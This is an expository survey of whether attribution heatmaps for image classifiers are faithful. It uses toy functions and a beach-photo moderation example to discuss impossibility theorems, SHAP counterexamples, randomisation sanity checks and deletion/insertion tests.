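People who call a heatmap faithful may have any of four requirements in mind. A map can meet one and fail the others. The requirement most users probably care about is that the map predicts what the classifier would do if the picture were different, and several theorems show that popular methods can't guarantee this.

### Four requirements that come apart

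The weakest requirement is completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the image's score minus the baseline's. Suppose the beach photograph scores 0.91, the baseline scores 0, and a program gives each of the fifty patches an equal share, 0.91/50, or 0.0182. That map is complete but useless, since any classifier that gave those two scores would get the same map.

Removal faithfulness means that removing the regions with the highest attributions changes the output most. *Confronting the Faithfulness Challenge with Post-hoc Model Explanations*, a workshop talk abstract from NeurIPS, more strictly requires each score to indicate how much the output changes when that feature is removed. The looser version doesn't imply completeness, because multiplying every value in a map by ten keeps the ranking but makes the total wrong by a factor of ten.

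A map has response faithfulness if a reader can use it to predict how the output responds to a stated change, such as fading the logo by a tenth or darkening the sky. Removal is one such change. The definition requires a stated change because fifty numbers aren't enough to describe how the score would respond to every possible edit of fifty patches.

Mechanism faithfulness, the most demanding kind, requires the map to identify the evidence that the network computes with. For example, one tiny network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ might pass $x_1$ straight to the output, while another computes $x_1 + x_2$ and then subtracts $x_2$. Their outputs agree on every input, so no experiment that only edits inputs and reads outputs can tell them apart, even though only the second uses $x_2$. The difference would show up if compressing the second network disturbed the subtraction.

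Sundararajan and colleagues want attribution methods to ignore this difference. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* discusses their axiom of implementation invariance, which requires identical attributions for any two networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs. Integrated Gradients satisfies it, and so does SHAP, which uses only outputs, so neither can reveal which of the two tiny networks is running. Grad-CAM uses feature maps inside the network, so it can give different heatmaps for equivalent networks, but that alone doesn't mean the heatmaps represent the mechanism correctly.

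An attribution map can also describe the classifier correctly and still mislead a reader about the world. Suppose $x_1$ records skin tone plus glare from the sun, $x_2$ records the glare alone from a patch of sea, and the classifier computes $x_1 - x_2$. Glare has nothing to do with whether a picture is explicit, but subtracting $x_2$ removes it from the skin measurement. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. Wilming and colleagues showed that SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients give suppressors nonzero importance, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* treats this as a failing of those methods. But the nonzero value correctly describes this classifier, because darkening the sea changes the score. The mistake is to read the red patch of sea on the map as a sign of explicit content.

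Stability is separate from all four. A program that paints the middle of every picture red is perfectly stable but ignores the classifier. *Signal or noise* compared networks that read electrocardiograms and differed only in their random seeds. Their attribution maps correlated at 0.52 on average, and at 0.57 for the simple task of recognising a normal rhythm. *Signal or noise* cites implementation invariance, but that axiom strictly applies only to networks that give equal outputs on every input, and networks with similarly high accuracy need not do so. Each map may still describe its own network correctly, but the low correlation is a good reason not to treat one network's map as a finding about hearts.

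### One feature and three functions

The gap between completeness and response faithfulness is already visible with one feature. Let $x$ be the strength of the logo, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and consider three invented classifiers that return raw scores:

$$f(x) = x$$

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 4x & x \le 0.5 \\ 3 - 2x & x \ge 0.5 \end{cases} \qquad h(x) = \begin{cases} 1 - x & x \le 0.5 \\ x & x \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

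The function $f$ climbs steadily. The function $g$ rises to 2 at $x = 0.5$ and falls back to 1 at $x = 1$. The function $h$ starts at 1, dips to 0.5 and then coincides with $f$.

| Function | $x=0$ | $x=0.25$ | $x=0.5$ | $x=0.9$ | $x=1$ | Attribution at $x=1$, baseline 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| $g$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| $h$ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

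For $g$, Integrated Gradients averages a slope of 4 over the first half of the path and a slope of −2 over the second, which gives $0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 2 = 1$. SHAP has only one feature to add, so its attribution is $g(1) - g(0) = 1$. Both methods also give $f$ the value 1. Yet fading the logo from 1 to 0.9 lowers $f$ by 0.1 and raises $g$ by 0.2. For an uploader whose photograph scores 1, a slightly fainter logo would help under $f$ and hurt under $g$, but the attribution is the same in both cases.

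The attribution of 1 is complete, and it correctly gives the effect of removing the logo entirely, which takes either score to 0. It is misleading only about the effect of fading the logo slightly.

Conversely, an attribution of 0 doesn't mean that the output ignores the feature. The function $h$ is identical to $f$ from $x = 0.5$ upwards, so a user who fades the logo a little sees the same response as with $f$. But the feature's attribution under $h$ is 0, because the score happens to be 1 at both ends.

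The plain gradient at $x = 1$ predicts the effect of small changes correctly, with slopes of 1, −2 and 1, but it predicts large changes badly. Extrapolating the slope of $g$ to $x = 0$ gives a score of 3, when the true value is 0.

### The impossibility theorem, premise by premise

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved that this isn't limited to one-feature toy models. Its main theorem has four parts.

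Completeness comes in a slightly more general form than before, because SHAP implementations often average over many baseline pictures. If $\mu$ is the distribution that the baselines come from, then

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,[f(X)]$$

A fixed black baseline is the special case where $\mu$ contains a single picture.

Linearity concerns classifiers in which features don't interact, so that the score is a sum $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. Each feature must then receive what the method would give it if its own term $f_j$ were the whole classifier. The lazy program fails this, since it awards the sky a fiftieth of the score even when the sky's term is zero. For non-interacting classifiers the two conditions together leave a method no freedom at all:

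$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\,[f_j(X_j)]$$

Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions. The plain gradient, Grad-CAM and LIME with its usual weights don't satisfy completeness, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

The result also requires a rich class of models. The user knows that the classifier belongs to some class of functions but not which function it is. For any response to feature $j$ that she might consider near the picture $x$, the class must contain functions that respond that way near $x$ and are piecewise linear further away. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition because they can reproduce any such piecewise linear function. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. Two small technical conditions also apply. The feature must be able to vary on both sides of its current value, and the baseline must sometimes fall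 outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about, as a black baseline does for any pixel that isn't nearly black. Bilodeau and colleagues work with continuous features but expect the same proof to work for discrete features with more than a few values, so it should also cover pixels with 256 brightness levels.

The remaining ingredient is a model of what the user does with the map. She has to choose between two hypotheses. Under the null hypothesis, the score responds to small changes in feature $j$ along some curve $g^{(0)}$, for instance a rising one. Under the alternative it follows a different curve $g^{(1)}$, for instance a falling one. Her test is any rule that takes the attributions, and nothing else, and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability that she rightly keeps the null hypothesis, taken for the least favourable classifier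 that follows $g^{(0)}$. Its sensitivity is the probability that she rightly rejects it, again for the least favourable classifier, this time among those that follow $g^{(1)}$. The theorem is that for every such rule,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin weighted to come up "reject" with probability 0.9, whatever the classifier, has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.1. No rule based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a better combination of the two.

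The formula for $\phi_j$ shows why. Suppose the score depends on feature $j$ alone, so that the other attributions are 0. The first term, $f_j(x_j)$, depends only on the function near the picture $x$. The second is an average over baselines, which depends partly on the function's values far from $x$, where nothing constrains them. Those distant values can be changed to give $\phi_j$ any chosen value without changing the function near $x$. So there are two classifiers with identical maps, one that follows $g^{(0)}$ near $x$ and one that follows $g^{(1)}$. If the user's rule rejects with probability $c$ given that map, its sensitivity is at most $c$ and its specificity at most $1-c$.

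This theorem is about response faithfulness, and it assumes completeness. It shows that a user can't reliably infer how the classifier responds from the fact that a method has the two properties the theorem names. Integrated Gradients has both, so Sarpong and Commey aren't quite right to describe the result as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials by Liu and colleagues, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the estimated risk to patients. The function $h$ shows why values near zero aren't enough to justify that conclusion. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, in a small enough neighbourhood, the plain gradient can distinguish a sensitive feature from an insensitive one without error, while complete and linear methods still aren't guaranteed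 to do better than random guessing.

### Are the bad cases typical?

Specificity and sensitivity here refer to the least favourable classifier in the class, but training doesn't pick functions at random, let alone adversarially. Perhaps most of the networks it produces have maps that can be trusted. The theorem shows that a user who relies only on the map has no guarantee of being right, but by itself it can't establish how often she will be wrong.

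Bilodeau and colleagues reply with an average-case calculation. They take the one-feature functions $f(x) = ax^n - x$, draw $a$ from a standard normal distribution, and compare the attribution with the slope at $x = 1$. They state that if the average of $X^n$ over the baselines lies between ½ and 1, the two have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time.

For example, when $n = 2$, the slope at $x = 1$ is $2a - 1$, which is positive when $a > 0.5$. If the baseline is −0.87 or 0.87 with equal probability, the attribution is about $0.24a - 1$, which is positive only when $a$ exceeds about 4.1. The attribution has the wrong sign for any $a$ between these thresholds, which happens about 31% of the time. But the statement seems to require baselines that average zero, as these do. With the single baseline 0.87, the average of $X^2$ is the same, so it still lies between ½ and 1, but the attribution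 is positive when $a > 0.53$ and has the wrong sign only about 1% of the time. The calculation therefore answers the objection for some baselines but strongly favours the attribution for others.

The experiments are more informative, since they use trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks from different random seeds on each of eight datasets. Three of the datasets contained images, and the networks averaged 99% accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST), 90% on clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and 80% on everyday objects (CIFAR-10). Each test used 20 examples. For the images, the features were single pixels, sampled ten at a time.

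The researchers used attributions for two tasks. The first was to predict whether raising a pixel's value would increase the score more than lowering it. The second was to identify pixels to which the score was unusually sensitive, meaning that it varied more than it did for 80% of comparison cases. To find the right answer for a pixel, the researchers ran the network on 20 copies of the picture with that pixel shifted by up to 10% of its range in either direction. To get an answer from the attribution, they compared it, or its absolute value in the second task, with a threshold, and they tried 40 thresholds.

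SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On the five tabular datasets, local methods sometimes did much better. These were the plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. On the images, all the methods performed about as well as guessing.

That is evidence that the bad cases aren't confined to contrived functions, but it doesn't transfer directly to a moderation service. A moderator cares about a torso or a logo, while the experiments tested single pixels, which are a much harder target because changing one hardly moves the score. For changes much smaller than 1% of the range, the researchers ran into rounding problems because the output didn't move at all. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but these experiments didn't test them. The networks were also small even for 2022. The plain gradient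 failed on images too, which is a little surprising given its guarantee for tiny changes. Bilodeau and colleagues conjecture that models of tabular data are simpler, so slopes predict more of their behaviour. These results suggest that nobody should assume, without checking, that a trained image classifier is one of the well-behaved cases.

### Stating the change and running the classifier

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the task and then querying the model. To find out whether the score would fall without the logo, an engineer can paint over the logo and rerun the classifier. The filler problem from the previous section remains, but she knows exactly which altered picture the answer refers to.

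For tasks that cover a range of changes, they calculate how many queries are enough. Take one pixel that may vary over an interval of length $\delta$, and suppose that the score either doesn't depend on it at all or moves by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in the interval. Suppose also that the score never changes faster than $L$ times the change in the pixel. A score that moves by $\varepsilon$ at some point must then differ from its original value over a stretch of about $2\varepsilon/L$, because it can't get there and back any faster. If a program draws $n$ values at random from the interval and reports a dependence whenever an output differs from the original, it never raises a false alarm, and

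$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the fraction is 0.4, so five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries rises steeply when several pixels can vary together. For a ten-pixel watermark under the same conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. That is about four times as many as SHAP needed for a hundred orderings of fifty patches, though the result comes with a guarantee.

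The guarantee depends on the value of $L$, which the owner of a real network rarely knows. If $L$ were 100 instead of 1, a single pixel would take about 575 queries to reach 90%. In practice an engineer would test a few edits that matter, such as fading, cropping or painting out the logo, instead of searching every combination of pixel values. The results have response faithfulness for those edits by construction, but they contain no information about the mechanism, as the two tiny networks showed.

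### Recourse against robustness

An uploader whose picture has been hidden may want to know what to change so that the service accepts it. Researchers call such an option recourse. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call an attribution method recourse sensitive if, whenever some change within the user's power would achieve her goal, the attribution points toward such a change. They call the method robust, a form of stability, if its attributions vary continuously with the picture, so that a slight change in the picture never makes them jump. They prove that for any reasonable measure of the user's goal based on the scores before and after a change, there is a continuous classifier for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

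Their running example is a website that checks profile pictures, inspired by van Erven's failed attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. The site computes $d$, the average brightness of the background minus that of the person, and accepts the picture if $d^2$ is large enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the site requires a difference of at least 0.3 in either direction and that the user can shift the background's brightness by up to 0.4.

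If $d = 0.2$, the user has to lighten the background, since darkening it by 0.4 gets her only to −0.2. If $d = -0.2$, she has to darken it. A recourse-sensitive attribution for background brightness is therefore positive at 0.2 and negative at −0.2, and if it is continuous, it must equal zero at some point in between. But every picture in between is rejected and fixable, and an attribution of zero doesn't show the user which way to change the background. The attribution must therefore either be discontinuous or fail to provide recourse for some fixable picture.

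Fokkema and colleagues ran existing attribution methods on two rejected pictures. For one, the gradient methods and LIME with automatic superpixels pointed towards more contrast. For the other, each map gave every pixel the same value, which was large and positive for LIME with hand-drawn regions, barely negative for SHAP, and zero for the rest. Brightening an entire picture evenly doesn't change its contrast, so none of those maps would have helped.

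Whether robustness and recourse sensitivity conflict depends on the classifier. If the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays in the set, then each rejected input has a single nearest acceptable one, and an attribution that points to it is both robust and recourse sensitive. Linear classifiers have this property. The contrast check doesn't, because its acceptable values lie in two separate ranges, and Fokkema and colleagues expect most neural networks to face the conflict for some inputs too. They would prioritize recourse over robustness, and they also suggest returning a set of options, such as "lighten the background or darken it", which need not jump the way a single attribution does.

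Unlike Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, this one covers every attribution method, complete or not, but the failure it proves occurs near inputs where the right advice changes. It also means instability isn't always a defect, because two nearly identical photographs can call for opposite advice, and a method that gave the same advice for both would be wrong about at least one.

### Correlated features and retrained models

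Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, reach a related conclusion about rankings. Suppose two features carry almost the same information, as annual income and debt-to-income ratio may in a credit model. Training the same model from one random seed may make it lean on income, and training from another may make it lean on the ratio, with equally good predictions. A ranking that stays the same across both models and places one feature above the other must be wrong about one of the models. So no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, all at once. (Complete has a different meaning here from the rest of this section: the ranking must order every pair of features and can't declare a tie.)

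The argument requires only that two such models exist. Caraker and colleagues also estimate the size of the effect for four model classes. For gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees one after another, the ratio of the two features' importance grows as $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. At $\rho = 0.9$ the ratio is about 5, although neither feature is more informative. For Lasso, a linear method that drops redundant features, the ratio is infinite. For random forests it approaches 1 as the number of trees grows, and for neural networks it depends on the starting weights. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, and they recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties.

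They checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. This establishes that the theorems follow from the axioms. Whether trained networks obey the axioms used for the sizes is an empirical question. (The preprint also states that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity incompatible, which they did not.)

The result applies only weakly to a heatmap of one upload, because it concerns global rankings, which average a feature's importance over many inputs, and compares models trained from different seeds. A service runs one classifier at a time, and the argument doesn't rule out a ranking that is faithful to that classifier. The result would matter to someone who reads a heatmap as a finding about explicit pictures in general, or who expects the same explanation after the service retrains.

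### Can SHAP rank an irrelevant feature highly?

Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues criticize SHAP more directly. They argue that even exact Shapley values, with no sampling error, can give importance to features that don't matter and none to those that do. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) give the following example with two yes-or-no features, renamed here for the beach.

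| Logo | Skin | Raw score |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| no | yes | 1.5 |
| no | no | −0.5 |

The photograph has both cues and scores 1. As long as the logo is there, the score is 1 whatever happens to the skin. SHAP starts from the average over all four rows, which is 0.75. Fixing the logo alone moves the average to 1, fixing the skin alone moves it to 1.25, and fixing both gives 1. The Shapley values are therefore

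$$\phi_{\text{logo}} = \tfrac12(1 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1.25) = 0$$

$$\phi_{\text{skin}} = \tfrac12(1.25 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.25$$

The attribution gives all the credit to the skin, which makes no difference while the logo is present, and none to the logo, which determines the score by itself.

Létoffé and colleagues define relevance through logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the output, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise. In the example, the logo alone is the only such set, so the skin is irrelevant.

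The group has addressed possible objections in several papers. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of yes-or-no features from four upwards, there is a classifier and an input for which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) extended the result to features with more than two values and classifiers with several classes, since critics might have objected that the original classifiers were too simple. Létoffé and colleagues describe further examples in which the score varies continuously with its inputs.

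A defender of SHAP could reply that it was never meant to measure this kind of relevance. Its values divide up the difference between the average score and the actual one, here the 0.25 between 0.75 and 1. The logo's zero is an average of two real effects, a rise of 0.25 when it comes first and a fall of 0.25 when it comes second. On this reading the values are correct, and the mistake is to take zero to mean "had no influence". Huang and Marques-Silva weaken this reply by showing that the smallest sets of changes that alter a prediction never include irrelevant features. In the beach example, removing the skin leaves the score at 1, while removing the logo moves it to 1.5. People often consult a heatmap to decide what to edit, and anyone who used the Shapley values for that here would wrongly choose the skin.

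Létoffé and colleagues quote one defence of SHAP from He and Shaposhnik, who acknowledge its published limitations but point to its "demonstrated effectiveness" and to discoveries in leading journals that relied on it. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity doesn't establish rigour, and they want the most significant of those conclusions reassessed. The discoveries that researchers confirmed by other means do show that SHAP can suggest good hypotheses, but it can still be wrong about a given prediction.

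Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum (2020), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the version of SHAP that fills in hidden features regardless of what is visible. That version doesn't help here because the features in the four-row table are already independent, so it gives the same averages as the conditional version and the logo still gets 0. Caraker and colleagues instead say that SHAP correctly computes Shapley values for each model, which is true, and the critics don't deny it.

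*On Correcting SHAP Scores* (2024) presents the earlier counterexamples as a problem in the theoretical foundations of SHAP scores, but still describes Shapley values as important in game theory and elsewhere. Létoffé and colleagues trace the problem to the function $v(S)$, which gives the value of a set $S$ of visible features. Instead of using an average score, they set $v(S) = 1$ if the features in $S$ are sufficient and 0 if they aren't. In the example, $v$ is 1 whenever the set includes the logo, so the logo gets 1 and the skin gets 0.

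Létoffé and colleagues compared their tool, nuSHAP, with the standard SHAP software. For a convolutional network on handwritten digits, they took 20 images and measured the overlap between the tools' lists of top-five pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.0 and never exceeded 0.06. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the tools. This fits the digit results, but on a small dataset of iris flowers the average overlap was 0.84.

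The digit result shows that the two tools disagree, but not which one describes the network better. For complex models, nuSHAP can't check sufficiency over all possible pictures, so it checks a sample. A set of pixels passes if no sampled picture that matches it gets a different class, so a small set may pass only because hardly any sampled pictures match it. Checking every possible picture would cause the opposite problem, making the sets too large. Image classifiers are known to change their output after tiny, deliberately chosen pixel changes, so guaranteeing the output for a photograph might require fixing nearly all of it, including the sky and the sand. A map that marks almost everything as relevant would be logically sound but of little use to a reviewer.

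## Tests that remove pixels or randomise the model

The standard SHAP software and nuSHAP picked almost entirely different pixels for the same handwritten digits, and nobody has a list of the correct pixels to judge them against. Several tests don't need one. Some randomise the classifier and check whether the heatmap changes. Others cover the pixels the heatmap marks and check whether the classifier's score changes.

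### Scrambling the classifier

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (another name for attribution maps), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from the modest requirement that destroying what a classifier has learned should change any heatmap that explains it. An edge detector, which outlines sharp changes in brightness, can't meet this requirement because it doesn't use a classifier. Yet its outlines closely resembled the output of some attribution methods.

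The parameter randomisation test by Adebayo and colleagues begins with the attribution map for a trained network. The experimenter replaces the last layer's weights with random numbers, recomputes the map for the same picture and measures how similar the two maps are. She then randomises the next layer down as well, and continues until no learned weights are left. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 stages for Inception v3, trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. They also tested smaller networks on digits and clothing.

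For the label randomisation test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a second network of the same design until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. This network has memorised its training pictures and can only guess on new ones. If its maps resemble those of a properly trained network, the maps can't reflect how pictures relate to labels.

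The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that neither guided method is fit for debugging a model.

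With several blocks of Inception randomised, the outline of a bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value had changed little. But the signs were scrambled, and a rank correlation that kept the signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline survives because the method multiplies each pixel's average slope by $x_i - x'_i$, the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels get 0 and bright ones tend to get large values, whether the network is trained or random. An engineer who looked only at the picture could mistake the map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a real explanation.

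### The check depends on the pictures

In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background is blank, so the digit is the only thing to highlight. A faithful map of a trained network highlights it, and the map of a random network may well do so too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similarity between the two maps is therefore not evidence against the method. They suspect the same problem with ImageNet, where photographs often show one centred object.

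They therefore designed tasks in which the right map should differ from anything an untrained network would produce. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained the network to name the one that belonged to a chosen group of five classes, which it did with an accuracy of about 0.77. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original check, marked only the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. The plain gradient did the same.

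Yona and Greenfeld present example maps instead of similarity scores, so their evidence is less systematic than that of Adebayo and colleagues, but it is enough to show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. They also worry that a check which both methods pass is too weak to help choose between them. The side-by-side task is closer to what a moderation service handles, since an upload with a swimmer and a logo contains at least two things to mark. A check on isolated objects could therefore reject a usable method.

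### The check depends on the similarity measure

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps in several ways, including the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in matching patches of two images. On Inception, Grad-CAM had some of the highest SSIM scores, together with the two methods that failed, so it passed because of the other comparisons.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic flaw in SSIM. For matching patches of maps $A$ and $B$, it multiplies two factors. One compares the patches' average values and never exceeds 1. The other compares their patterns:

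$$\text{pattern factor} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c}$$

Here cov is the covariance, which is high when both patches have their bright and dark spots in the same places, var is the variance and $c$ is a small constant. If the two maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and the pattern factor is close to zero. With $c = 0.0009$, a common setting for maps scaled from 0 to 1, and a variance of 0.05 in each patch, the factor is about 0.009. A low SSIM is supposed to indicate a good method, so pure noise scores very well. Gradient maps of deep networks are rather noisy, which improves their scores in this comparison.

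In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a vision transformer for medical images, two measures gave conflicting results after the network was fully randomised. The top tenth of patches in the network's built-in maps before and after randomisation overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The two maps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own would suggest a clear failure. Overlap is the better guide here because cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values.

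Binder and colleagues also object to the randomising itself. If the early layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, whatever its weights, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after the later layers are randomised. Strong signals also tend to keep contributing more than weak ones. Suppose two equally large groups of inputs feed a neuron, and every signal in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other. By their formula, with random weights, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. In some networks, skip connections also carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one such layer in ResNet-34, the class scores before and after remained clearly correlated, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

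The researchers noticed this because two kinds of test gave conflicting results. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score back through the network layer by layer, scored poorly on the randomisation test. When the researchers blurred the regions that each map ranked highest, the same methods clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Several of the researchers helped to invent LRP and so had a stake in the result, but their argument about SSIM doesn't depend on LRP. They accept that a map should respond to the weights, but advise using the check only as pass or fail, never to rank the methods that pass.

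*Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the randomisation test but omits SSIM because of these findings. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still uses SSIM and treats the test as a supplementary diagnostic. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two changes to the test, one that averages out noise by sampling and one that avoids similarity measures.

These objections also affect how new results should be read. *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on crop diseases, ran the randomisation test on 40 images of apple leaves. Randomising the final classification layer reduced the rank correlation between Grad-CAM's new and original maps to 0.39. For SmoothGrad the correlation was still 0.75, and it rose to 0.81 when the last feature block was also randomised. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test and that much of its map is determined by image structure, independent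 of what the classifier learned. But the correlation fell to 0.32 once the next few blocks were randomised, and to 0.26 for a fully random network, so SmoothGrad evidently depended on the learned weights in the blocks that were still intact at 0.81.

### What a pass leaves open

It is easy to write a worthless program that passes both checks. For example, a program could use the classifier's weights to seed a random-number generator and overlay the resulting noise on the photograph. Changing a single weight changes the whole map, so the program scores nearly perfectly, but its maps contain no information about the torso or the logo.

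Sarpong and Commey call randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. The plain gradient, for example, passes them, but in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments it did about as well as guessing at predicting how single pixels affect an image classifier's score. Passing shows that a method is not just detecting edges. It provides no evidence that the brightest region of a particular map matters more than the next brightest, which can only be tested by altering the image.

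### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test covers the regions of an image in the order the attribution map ranks them, highest first, and records the classifier's confidence after each step. If the map ranks regions well, confidence should fall early. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the regions in the same order, so confidence should rise early if the ranking is good.

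This example uses invented confidences and divides the beach photograph into only four patches. Map A ranks the patches in the order logo, torso, sand, sky, and Map B ranks them in reverse.

| Patches covered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, map A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Confidence, map B | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The usual summary is the area under the curve. With $n$ patches and confidence $c_k$ after $k$ of them are covered,

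$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{c_{k-1}+c_k}{2}$$

For map A, the four averages are 0.7, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.15. They add up to 1.5, and a quarter of that gives an area of 0.375. For map B, the averages are 0.875, 0.825, 0.65 and 0.3, which give an area of about 0.66. A smaller area is better in the deletion test, so map A scores better.

Computing map A's insertion curve takes no further runs, provided the filler is the same. Restoring the logo to a fully covered photograph gives the same picture as covering everything except the logo in map B's order, and that picture scores 0.5. The whole insertion curve for map A is 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9. Its area is again 0.66, which is now good because a higher area is better in insertion. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that inserting the most important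 features is equivalent to deleting the least important. Published results can still differ between the two tests because many researchers delete with black and insert into a blur.

The area depends only on the order of the patches. The curve would be the same whether map A gave the logo 0.9 and the torso 0.01 or gave them 0.31 and 0.30. A good area is therefore evidence for the looser form of removal faithfulness, but not evidence that the attribution values are right. Gevaert and colleagues describe Sensitivity-n, an alternative by Ancona and colleagues that uses the values. It removes many random sets of $n$ pixels and correlates each change in output with the total attribution of the pixels removed.

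### Lost evidence or strange filler?

Covering a patch removes evidence, but it also adds something that may not have appeared in the classifier's training images. The area under the curve therefore can't show whether the score fell from 0.9 to 0.5 because the logo mattered or because a black square in the corner disrupts this classifier. In the second case, a square over empty sky could have caused the same fall.

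Wu and colleagues tested three maps, one of them random noise, on a photograph of a linnet, a small finch, that a vision transformer had recognised. They replaced pixels with the picture's average colour in the order each map gave. After 30% of the pixels were gone, the probability of "linnet" had dropped by more than 0.9 for all three maps, and it hardly changed after that, so all three scored well. Across thousands of pictures and three transformers, random maps on average matched several published methods on the usual removal scores and beat some of them.

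One partial remedy is to remove fewer pixels, as Gevaert and colleagues do by stopping once 15% are covered, before the image becomes too unrealistic. Another is to replace a region with a blurred copy, as Binder and colleagues did, which keeps the colours but loses the texture. More ambitious proposals change either the classifier or how information is removed.

### Retraining on the damaged pictures

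Remove and Retrain (ROAR), from Hooker and colleagues, tries to ensure that the classifier has seen the filler for removed pixels during training. According to *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), the experimenter removes the top-ranked share of pixels from every training picture, trains a new classifier on the result and measures its accuracy, then repeats this with larger shares. If the maps had found the informative pixels, accuracy should drop steeply. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that Hooker and colleagues found several attribution methods did little better than random rankings.

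That result is about the new classifiers. Suppose every explicit training picture contains both bare skin and the logo, and the classifier in service relies on the logo alone. A faithful map marks the logo. When ROAR deletes the logo everywhere, the new classifier learns to use skin instead, and accuracy falls only from, say, 95% to 94%. The faithful map scores very badly because a different classifier could use another cue. Gevaert and colleagues leave ROAR out of their benchmark for this reason. They add that retraining doesn't guarantee that the filler becomes meaningless, because the shape and position of the filled area may reveal the class, as when a grey silhouette is still recognisable as a torso.

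ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Comparing five methods at five levels of removal takes 25 training runs, and more if each run is repeated to account for the random starting weights.

### Less conspicuous filler

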